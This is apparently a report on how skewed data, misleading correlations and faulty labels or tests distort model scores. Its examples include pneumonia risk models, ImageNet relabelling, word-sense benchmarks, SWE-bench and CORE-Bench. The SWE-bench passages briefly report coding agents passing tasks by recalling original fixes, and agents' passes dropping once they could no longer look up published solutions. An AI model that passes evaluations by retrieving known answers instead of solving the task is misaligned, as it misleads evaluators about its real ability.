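A model can score well while ignoring a rare class, such as the bush fires in Brodley and Friedl's data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) studied 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom 10.9% died. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 89% of the time but miss every death.

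A model may make more mistakes on members of an under-represented group, whichever class they belong to. *Deep-Learning-Based Assessment of Breast Arterial Calcification on Mammography* (2026) gives the example of models that detect calcium in the arteries of the breast. The condition is much more common in older women, so models trained on samples with extra positive cases may be less reliable for younger women.

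A model's worse performance for one group can stem only partly from that group's small share of the training data. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) examined models that outline the heart in MRI scans and whose performance differs by race. A classifier could tell Black from White patients about 95% of the time from the models' internal activity, whatever the mix of patients in the training data. Attribution maps for race classifiers highlighted mainly regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. The images themselves differ between the groups, so balancing the number of patients from each group may not remove the performance gap.

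A misleading correlation makes a model right for the wrong reason. In a well-known collection of skin images, colourful plasters tend to appear near benign lesions and rulers beside malignant ones, as *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) notes. A model that has learned to look for rulers will miss a cancer photographed without one. *ICON decomposition* (2026) measures this kind of reliance in skin-cancer models as

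reliance = accuracy on test data with the artefact − accuracy on clean test data

A model that scores 95% on the first and 70% on the second has a reliance of 25 points.

The fourth kind is a difference between the training data and the data on which the model is tested or used. This can produce a score that does not predict how well the model will do elsewhere. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a plan for a study of prostate biopsies, explains that if one scanner handled most of the severe cases, a model may learn to recognise that scanner's images. Its score will then be too high if the test data have the same link between scanner and severity, and poor if they do not.

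*Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* (2026) found a misleading correlation in photographs of the inside of the ear. In a dataset from Ohio, all 117 images in one photographic style showed normal ears, while most of the 90 in another style showed fluid behind the eardrum. Models trained on this dataset or a similar one from Chile reached an AUC above 0.90 on images from the same source, but failed on images from elsewhere. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

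### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a test has 950 common cases and 50 rare ones. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Group | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 912 | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Rare | 50 | 30 | 60% | 6.9 points |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% | 0.7 points |

The overall score barely reflects the problem. If accuracy on the rare cases fell from 60% to 40%, it would drop by only one point. The score also depends on the mix of cases. In a specialist clinic where half the patients had the rare condition, the same model would be right only 78% of the time.

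A tool that reported only "60%" for the rare group would also mislead, because with 50 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The gap between the rare and common groups is still far too large to be chance, but a developer could not tell whether a new version that scored 66% was better. Three correct answers out of five would also give 60%, but with a standard error of 22 points, so the tool has to show the size of each group next to its score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, which may be hard to find for a rare condition.

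### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

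The project also tried a method that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk without hospital treatment, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

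The rule was right about the data. Nobody had recorded a death wrongly, so no check of the labels would have found a fault. But the data and the decision concern different quantities:

- The data show P(death | patient's features, usual care).
- The decision depends on P(death | patient's features, sent home).

For most patients, the risk of dying with usual care may be fairly close to the risk of dying at home, but for asthma patients "usual care" meant intensive care. Suppose 8% of them die with that care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all patients is 11%. A model that correctly learned the 8% would rank asthma patients as safer than average to send home.

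The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered risk. The researchers knew how to deal with that pattern, for example by removing the asthma feature or training without asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns they could not see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

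Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets with a model that is both readable and accurate. It computes a risk score by adding a baseline, one curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A patient with a 10% risk has a score of about −2.2, and a fever that adds 1 to the score raises the risk to about 23%. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the AUCs of logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846).

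The asthma pattern appeared again, as a term that lowered the score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently considered such rates normal, and the dataset recorded them as 0.

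An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less safe, because the model could learn part of the same effect from related features such as wheezing. The test score doesn't measure whether the repair worked, because the asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care. A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on them but be safer to use for admissions.

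### An audit of lung scans

Someone found the asthma pattern by reading the model's rules. In *Insights into Data through Model Behaviour*, Wong, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) set out to audit data using explanations. They trained a prototype model on a dataset, ran the same data through it, and used the GSInquire method to mark the parts of each image that most affected the model's output. They then inspected those parts for signs of a data fault.

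The audit covered two collections of CT scans. One came from a public contest to predict how lung function declines in patients with pulmonary fibrosis, and the other served to detect COVID-19. The prototypes were using several things that had nothing to do with disease:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Wrong calibration data, which altered the range of values in the scans | Remove the incorrect calibration data |
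| Artificial padding around some images | Reduce the padding's effect before training |
| Circular artefacts | Reduce the artefacts before training |
| The table under the patient | Remove it automatically |

Wong and colleagues report that models trained after these repairs performed significantly better and relied on the right visual signs, such as honeycomb patterns in the lungs. The evidence for the improved performance comes from two other papers.

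For the fibrosis data, the new model was Fibrosis-Net, which Wong, Lu and colleagues (2021) present in *Fibrosis-Net*. It predicts how much air a patient will be able to breathe out, in millilitres. The contest scored each prediction as

L = −√2·Δ/σ − ln(√2·σ)

where Δ is the size of the error, capped at 1,000 ml, and σ is the model's stated uncertainty, which counts as at least 70 ml. Higher scores are better. Fibrosis-Net scored −6.8188, and the winner of the contest scored −6.8305. For a model with a stated uncertainty of 200 ml, that difference is equivalent to less than 2 ml of average error. The test set had only about 28 patients.

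Even this small gain may not come from the data repairs. Fibrosis-Net had a new architecture, which a search program designed using scans from 2,116 other patients. It was compared with other teams' models, not with a version of Fibrosis-Net trained on the unrepaired data.

The COVID-19 result has the same gap. Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020), in *COVIDNet-CT*, noticed in early experiments that their network was using the scanner table and imaging artefacts. They added a step that removes everything outside the patient's body, and the final network reached 99.1% accuracy. An older architecture, ResNet-50, reached 98.7%, but that comparison tests the architecture, not the removal step. Accuracy on this test set might not have shown the step's benefit anyway, because the test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, and a network that used the table could have scored well on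 both.

The audit is therefore good evidence that explanations can expose visible faults in real medical data, but it does not show how much the repairs improved the models.

### Repairs tested against a control

To isolate the effect of a data repair, researchers must train the same model with and without it, then test both versions on data that lacks the misleading correlation. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. They added a mark to every MNIST training image of the digit 6, using a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature in separate experiments. In the test images, the mark appeared equally often on all ten digits, so it no longer helped identify the digit.

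Their method, DictXAI, rewrites each image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, such as short pen strokes, plus a small remainder, then scores how much each pattern contributed to the network's output. The researchers removed the patterns that overlapped most with the mark, retrained the network on the resulting images, and repeated the experiment with five random starting points. At its best, the retrained network came within 0.7 points of a network trained on clean images when the mark was a stripe, 0.2 points when it was a signature, and 0.0 points when it was a dotted line.

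Four of the five rival explanation methods did no better than the unrepaired network on the stripe and the dotted line. Removing the parts they identified distorted the digits as well as the mark, and in some cases the retrained networks still relied on the mark. A method can point to the right area and still repair the data poorly. The researchers also told each method, including DictXAI, exactly where the mark was, whereas a developer with unfamiliar data would have to find it first.

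Experiments on real medical images give less clear results. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung et al., 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. Existing models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases too, which suggests that they used signs of one disease as a clue to another. Training on both edited and real X-rays raised the AUC by 3–19% on two collections, and by 1–11% for five of six diseases in external tests. But the comparison model was a public one trained on a different selection of scans, and the new model had 136,000 additional synthetic images. The new model also tended to overcorrect, underestimating one disease when another was present, because each edited image showed only one added disease.

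*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) has a better control for the amount of data. It trains models to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays in which the diagnosis is linked to the view (how the X-ray was taken). One model trains on the biased data alone. Three others train on sets twice that size, one enlarged with repeated images, one with ordinary random alterations and one with edited copies that show a different view. The edited copies reduced reliance on the view without making the model worse at detecting fluid. The test used edits from a different image generator, so a model could not do well just by learning the first generator's quirks.

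A successful repair can lower a model's score on the usual test. *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a model that grades pressure sores in photographs. After retraining with patches that partly covered the area around the sore, its accuracy on 38 new hospital photographs rose from 75% to 89%. That is a gain of about five photographs, so it is only suggestive. On the original validation images, a standard measure of detection quality fell from 0.96 to 0.85.

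### Finding subgroups with high error

Developers can compute accuracy for groups they already suspect, such as patients over 80. Slice discovery programs search for groups that nobody has named. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition of an error slice, a subgroup S whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold τ:

E[error | S] − E[error] > τ

In the example with 1,000 cases, the rare group's error rate is 40% and the overall rate is 5.8%. The difference is 34.2 percentage points, so the group is an error slice for any threshold below that.

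The search method depends on the kind of data. For tables, *CASPER* (2026) describes a program called Slice Finder, which can search in two ways. It can train a decision tree to separate items the model gets wrong from those it gets right, and select the branches with high error, which form groups that never overlap. Alternatively, it can test combinations of feature values step by step, from "over 80" to "over 80 and diabetic", and keep those whose extra error is statistically significant.

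Testing many combinations of feature values produces false alarms. With ten features that each take five values, there are 50 single values and 1,125 pairs. If none of these groups really had extra error, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 59 of them. A program has to correct for this, or a developer has to confirm each flagged group on new data.

Photographs have no columns to combine, so a program called Domino first turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers, as do an image and a caption that matches it. Domino then groups images that are alike in both their content and the model's errors on them. For each group, it picks the best-fitting phrase from a list of candidates. A developer might see "mice on sofas" next to a high error rate.

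Hard group boundaries can make results unstable, because moving a few borderline items in or out changes a small group's error rate. *GH-ESD* instead scores how well each item fits a description, from 0 to 1, and checks whether errors are more common among items that fit better.

To compare such programs, researchers plant groups with known errors and check whether the programs find them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten items that a program ranks as most typical of a group it found and counts how many belong to the planted group. This score can overstate the program's accuracy. If all ten items belong to the planted group but only 60 of the found group's 200 items do, the score is 100%. *CB-SLICE* therefore also reports the share for the whole found group, which is 30% in this example.

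None of these programs can find a group that is missing from the test data. They also treat the recorded labels as correct, so a batch of wrong labels looks just like a group on which the model fails. For example, ImageNet's "canoe" class would be an extreme error slice for a model that correctly recognised the kayaks labelled as canoes. A tool that reports a slice should therefore also show the results of a label check on it.

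### Comparing two datasets in readable terms

When a model does well on one dataset and badly on another, a developer needs to know how the two differ. Statistical tests can detect a difference, but a developer can't tell what to change from a single number for its size. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) proposes several ways to describe the difference with examples.

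One method uses prototypes, which are typical cases. It assigns every record to its closest prototype, then compares the share of each dataset assigned to each prototype. Babbar and colleagues applied this to men and women in data from the 1994 US census. One prototype was a 40-year-old with 13 years of education, on the census scale, and an income of at least $50,000. A much larger share of the men than of the women was close to it. The method also compares the average distance to the prototype, which shows whether the records assigned to it resemble it.

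Another method finds the records that contribute most to a feature being more important in one dataset than in another. Babbar and colleagues split loan applicants' records by an outside agency's risk score and looked for such records among applicants with scores above 70. Of the 50 most influential applicants, 44 (88%) had defaulted, compared with 26% of all applicants with scores above 70, even though they had long credit histories and almost no late payments. These records could be unusual but correct, or they could be mislabeled.

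For images, the program trains a network to tell the two datasets apart and shows the examples, or prototypes, that the network relies on. Babbar and colleagues tested this on two sets of mammograms, one selected to have more dense breast tissue than the other. The eight prototypes showed the difference in density, and five repetitions on resampled data gave the same result. In a test with photographs of office and household objects, 400 prototypes covered 64 of the 65 kinds of object.

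In both image tests, the researchers had built in the main difference, so they knew the right answer. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to judge such explanations when the difference is unknown. A readable difference may also have no effect on the model's errors, so a developer has to measure its effect separately. Comparing collections of text also requires first finding concepts that people can read.

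### When skew is a fault

One objection to calling skew a fault is that it often reflects the world accurately. Most people with pneumonia survive, and in 1994 fewer women than men had high incomes. A dataset without these imbalances would be less accurate.

The objection is right that skew alone is not a fault. Whether it is one depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as correct for a health insurer, which wants to forecast what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment. It would be unethical to collect data suited to the doctor's question, because that would mean withholding care from asthma patients. The alternatives are to change the model using expert knowledge or not to use it for this decision.

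The rulers in skin images are a similar case. If doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, a ruler in a clinic's archived image is a real sign of danger. But it reflects a doctor's judgement, so it doesn't help someone photographing a mole at home.

To determine whether skew is a fault, an explanation tool needs a description of the model's intended use, including who it will serve, what mix of cases to expect and what decision will follow. Making every group the same size by default is risky. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivals would greatly overestimate ordinary pneumonia patients' risk of death unless someone adjusted its probabilities.

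A dataset whose skew reflects the real population can still contain too little data about a group. In the fibrosis contest's data, 79% of the patients were men, which is consistent with studies showing that the disease affects men and women differently. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about six women, too few to tell whether a model works for women.

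## Benchmarks where checking the data changed the apparent failures

The best way to find out how many of a model's failures were only apparent is to rescore its original answers with a corrected answer key, because any change in the score then comes from the key. If researchers instead rerun the model on repaired tasks, other things may have changed too, such as the wording of the tasks or the software around the model. A fault rate measured on the items that models fail also does not apply to the whole benchmark, because wrong labels are more common among those items.

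### ImageNet relabelled from scratch

Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so their fault rates describe the whole set. They trained seven annotators and gave them groups of related classes, such as terriers. The annotators looked through the images of each class, agreed on a definition, and then marked every object that stood out at first glance and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Models suggested possible objects, which may have influenced some choices. The annotators were not wildlife experts and relied on online sources to identify species. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" came from a biologist in Utah and actually showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same.

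About 12% of the original labels were wrong, since 8.3% of the images contain ImageNet objects but not the recorded one, and 3.8% contain no ImageNet object. Of all the images, 33.3% have more than one valid label.

The researchers then scored ten models against both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid label. Under the new labels, a model is right if it names any of the objects marked in the image. The table shows five of the ten.

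| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images and captions | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised classifier | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

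Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, gained 5 to 6 points after the labels were corrected, while supervised models gained at most 1.2. This is probably because the supervised models learned some of ImageNet's mistakes from its training labels. Repeating a wrong label earns them a point under the original labels but not under the corrected ones.

The published scores allow a rough check of this explanation for EVA-02. The model gave a corrected label for about 1,400 of the 4,150 images that have a wrong label but contain some other ImageNet object. Those answers alone should have raised its score by nearly three points. But EVA-02 matched about 43,940 of the original labels and has only about 42,570 correct answers on images whose original label was valid, so the remaining 1,370 or so matches must have been with wrong labels. Losing credit for those matches cancelled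 nearly all of the gain.

A similar calculation for GPT-5.4 separates label errors from ambiguity. Its score rose by about 2,450 images, but it gave the corrected label for only about 1,830 of the 4,150 wrongly labelled ones. At least 620 of the gains, or a quarter, must therefore come from images where the original label was right but incomplete and GPT-5.4 had named another object in the image.

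An earlier re-annotation of 625 of the classes by the same group suggests that having few failures left to correct isn't the only reason accurate classifiers gain little. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at images that had a wrong original label and only one valid new one. InternVL3.5, a language model that ranked 11th of 13 overall, came first on these images with 39.0%, while EVA-02, first overall, came 12th with 26.8%. The paper concludes that the more a model relies on the training data, the less it gains from new labels.

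The same study found that the test set-up could matter even more than the labels. When LLaVA-OneVision chose from a list of all 1,000 class names, it gave a name that was not on the list 26.8% of the time. It scored 52.8% on the new labels when all those answers counted as failures, and 62.8% when each was matched to the closest name on the list. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o matched 99.6% of the original labels when it chose from four options with the wrong ones picked at random, but only 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000.

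Accepting several labels per image also makes the test more lenient. To compensate, Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 image regions, each containing exactly one annotated object. On these crops, SigLIP2-g scored 78.9% and EVA-02 77.8%, although EVA-02 leads by more than two points on whole images. EVA-02's lead on whole images may come partly from the object's surroundings.

The new labels do not cover other benchmarks that use ImageNet's classes. To estimate the errors in those, the researchers counted how often the recorded label differed on images where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed. It differed for 11.2% of such images in ImageNet-V2, compared with 4.7% in ImageNet with the new labels. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images. That assumption is less plausible for ImageNet-A, where the same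 method gives 433 errors in 7,500 images. Its builders selected images that a classifier got wrong, and the two models may well make the same mistake on those.

### Word senses, with corrections to both test and training labels

A word-sense disambiguation program decides which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected test labels and replaced training labels, so the effects of the two changes can be compared.

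For the test labels, the researchers started from a benchmark of 4,917 items that another team had corrected in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the researchers selected the 363 on which at least six variants disagreed with the recorded sense. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each, without knowing the recorded one. If at least two agreed, their choice became the label. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no agreed answer, leaving 4,861.

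One of the changed items is a sentence about a study that "focuses on a microbe found on Earth". In the old label, "study" meant the activity of inspecting something in detail. All three lexicographers chose the sense meaning a written report, because the next sentence refers to "the report".

The researchers scored each system's existing answers against three versions of the labels:

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
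|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% |

SANDWiCH and ESCHER are specialised systems trained for this task. SANDWiCH beats all three language models on the original labels but trails them by about ten points on the latest labels, though the systems themselves did not change. 190 of GPT-5.5's answers count as wrong under the 2022 labels but right under the 2026 labels, and only five changed the other way.

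GPT-5.5 had an advantage because its disagreements determined which items the lexicographers saw. If it had repeated a wrong label, that label would have stayed and GPT-5.5 would have kept the point. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points in the same step, compared with GPT-5.5's 3.8. Using GPT-5.5 to select the items therefore explains little of the gain, although language models may share preferences that the specialised systems lack.

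For the training labels, the researchers had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, the standard training collection. It disagreed with 21.3% of the existing labels. No human checked these changes, so 21.3% is not an error rate. The researchers then retrained three older systems, including ESCHER, with no other change. ESCHER's results separate the two effects:

| ESCHER's training labels | 2022 test labels | 2026 test labels |
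|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.5's | 84.8% | 88.1% |

Correcting the test raised the same model's score by 2.0 or 3.3 points (across a row) by removing failures that were only apparent. Part of that gain came from removing the 56 items. Repairing the training data raised the score on the same test by 5.5 or 6.8 points (down a column) because the model made fewer mistakes, so for this system it mattered more than correcting the test. The better-trained model also gained more from the test corrections, since it gave more correct answers that the old labels marked wrong.

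The 88.1% figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.5 both produced the training labels and selected the test items for review. Philippov and colleagues give more weight to the original human test labels, which GPT-5.5 had no part in. ESCHER's score on those labels rose from 79.6% to 82.4%. A system that had only learned to imitate GPT-5.5 would be more likely to do worse on them.

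The pattern of gains also suggests that the systems had learned from the old training labels to choose a word's most frequent sense too often. WordNet, the dictionary in use, lists that sense first, and it accounted for 73.7% of the original training labels but 68.1% of the new ones. After retraining, the three systems gained between 11.7 and 17.6 points on test items where a later sense was correct, and lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points where the first sense was correct.

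Labels were only part of what limited these systems. On the original test labels, BEM, another of the three, scored 77.7% with the old training labels, and a modern version of it scored 80.8%. With the new training labels, BEM reached 81.1% and the modern version reached 83.6%.

Some of the remaining mismatches are ambiguous. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items. Merging senses that are nearly the same raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.6% to 98.7%, so about 70% of its remaining mismatches were between such senses.

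### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks can have a different kind of fault because they use hidden software tests instead of labels. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a past repair to an open-source Python program. An agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy tests from the original repair. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

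Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

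That percentage applies only to tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the true share of faulty tasks may be higher than 16%, but the audit gives no reason to think it is close to 59%.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One such task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code saying, for example, that a value should be text, and the task was to make it show them. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing a function with that name, which does not appear in the task description.

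An agent might solve the problem correctly but name its function `read_type_hint`, or add the code to an existing function. The test file's import would then fail before any tests ran, and the benchmark would record a failure without checking whether the diagrams are right.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for behaviour the description did not request. In one task, the original fix corrected three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

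An agent can also pass tests like these by remembering the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

OpenAI did not publish a corrected score. The closest substitute is *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which had two language models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks and judge whether a reasonable, correct solution could fail. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of tasks with known status, the pair had flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

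Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks from the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard. They included only solutions that had not broken anything else in the program. They used a language model to loosen the tests wherever these required something the task description left open. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept both the original repair and the solutions that had passed before. Of the failed solutions, 61% passed the new tests.

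If all of these were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. All but two would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound because looser tests can also accept wrong solutions.

To see how often that might happen, Aggarwal and Hu made the language model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the failed solutions to these tasks, 29% then passed, most of them on just five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. When allowed to leave the tests unchanged, the model did so for all 79 tasks. This is only limited reassurance, because the same model had been one of the two judges that didn't flag these tasks.

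### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit.

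The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critique published the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, used Claude to check 100 random tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required behaviour. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. A random sample includes tasks that models pass, where such faults are easiest to find.

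OpenAI again gave no corrected score. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. To check a rewritten description, they gave it to an engineer who had not seen the original task and required that engineer's solution to pass the hidden tests. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

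OpenAI had reported a best score of 80.3% on the old version, but the difference of 19 points does not measure the effect of the repairs. The new scores come from new runs, some with newer models, on a set without the discarded tasks. Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access so that agents could not look up published solutions, and this would tend to lower scores. They report that when another team blocked access, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

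One repaired task involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. When the program could not read an application's name, agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The task description did not say to remove ".app", and a competent programmer could not have guessed this. No system that the researchers had tested on the old version solved the task. After they added a sentence about removing ".app", all five systems in the comparison did.

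Other failures came from the grader. It had to update certain files before running the hidden tests, and it could not do so if the agent had edited them. This caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The problem stopped once the researchers repaired the grader. Of the 391 repaired tasks, 228 had faults in the grading software or its environment, which inspecting the answers would not have revealed.

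*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, has a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It repaired the tests for 63 tasks without changing the task descriptions, then scored the same solutions from Claude Opus 5.5 against both versions. The pass rate rose by 38.1 percentage points. For Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model, it rose from 15.2% to 31.0%. These tasks had all needed repair, so the gains would be smaller on a benchmark where most tests are sound. Some repaired tests may also be too lenient, which would raise the pass rate by accepting wrong solutions.

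### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce results from a scientific paper. In the hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports three scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The task counts below are inferred from the percentages on the project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

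| Agent program | Grading | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 95% | 42 of 44 |

The first increase came from using a different program to run the model, with the same questions and recorded answers. Auditing the answers would not have helped, because Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent did fail the additional 16 tasks, but those failures don't show that the model could not do them.

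Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%). Kapoor does not know why Opus 4.5 improved so much with Claude Code. Its developers may have tuned it to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The second increase came from correcting the grading. The benchmark's builders had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. The usual formula for three runs is

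x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3)

where x̄ is the average result and s is the standard deviation. If the three runs gave 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, any answer between about 0.62 and 0.82 would pass. But some code gives exactly the same result every time, so s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent whose answer differed only in the last decimal place then failed.

Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. After reading the model's answers, the researchers marked eight tasks as correct. They also removed one task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 35 passes plus eight would make 43 of 44, or 98%. The reported 95% fits the two failures Kapoor describes. In one, the agent could not resolve conflicts between software packages, and in the other, it did not identify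 the relevant results.

The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Other agents may have lost points to the same grading errors, so it would be unfair to compare their scores with the 95%. When the builders created the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough for these errors to matter.

### Failures that remain after correction

Most of the language models' apparent failures on ImageNet remained after the labels were corrected. GPT-5.4 had about 13,200 failures under the original labels and about 10,800 under the new ones, a drop of less than a fifth. Roughly half of the remaining failures are on images where the annotators marked only the original label. GPT-5.4 got 19% of these images wrong, compared with 3% for EVA-02, a gap that wrong labels or multiple valid answers can't easily explain.

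The test set-up may explain some of GPT-5.4's failures. The model answered in its own words, and a program matched each answer to the nearest class name. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 77.6% when tested this way and 82.4% when given the list of classes. A similar difference for GPT-5.4 would account for only part of the failures.

The new annotations also show a real weakness in the supervised classifiers. Volkov and colleagues marked objects that appear as toys, drawings or other imitations. On images with a single valid label, EfficientNetV2 scored 88.8% overall but 79.0% on the 410 images of imitations. GPT-5.4's score fell by only about two points.

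Coding agents also fail sound tasks. From their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues selected 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Selecting for failure could have favored faulty tasks, but experts reviewed the candidates and removed three. Each of the 51 was solved by at least one system. Claude Opus 5 solved 98.0% of them, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, solved 52.9%.

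## Tracing behaviour to training data and describing datasets

Some of the failures that remain under a corrected test come from the training data. A developer can look for their source in two ways. Training data attribution works backwards from something the model did to the examples that contributed to it. Dataset description starts from the data and summarises their contents in terms people can read. Both methods identify only possible causes. To test one, someone has to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

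### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure what a training example contributes is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. This takes one retraining per example, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

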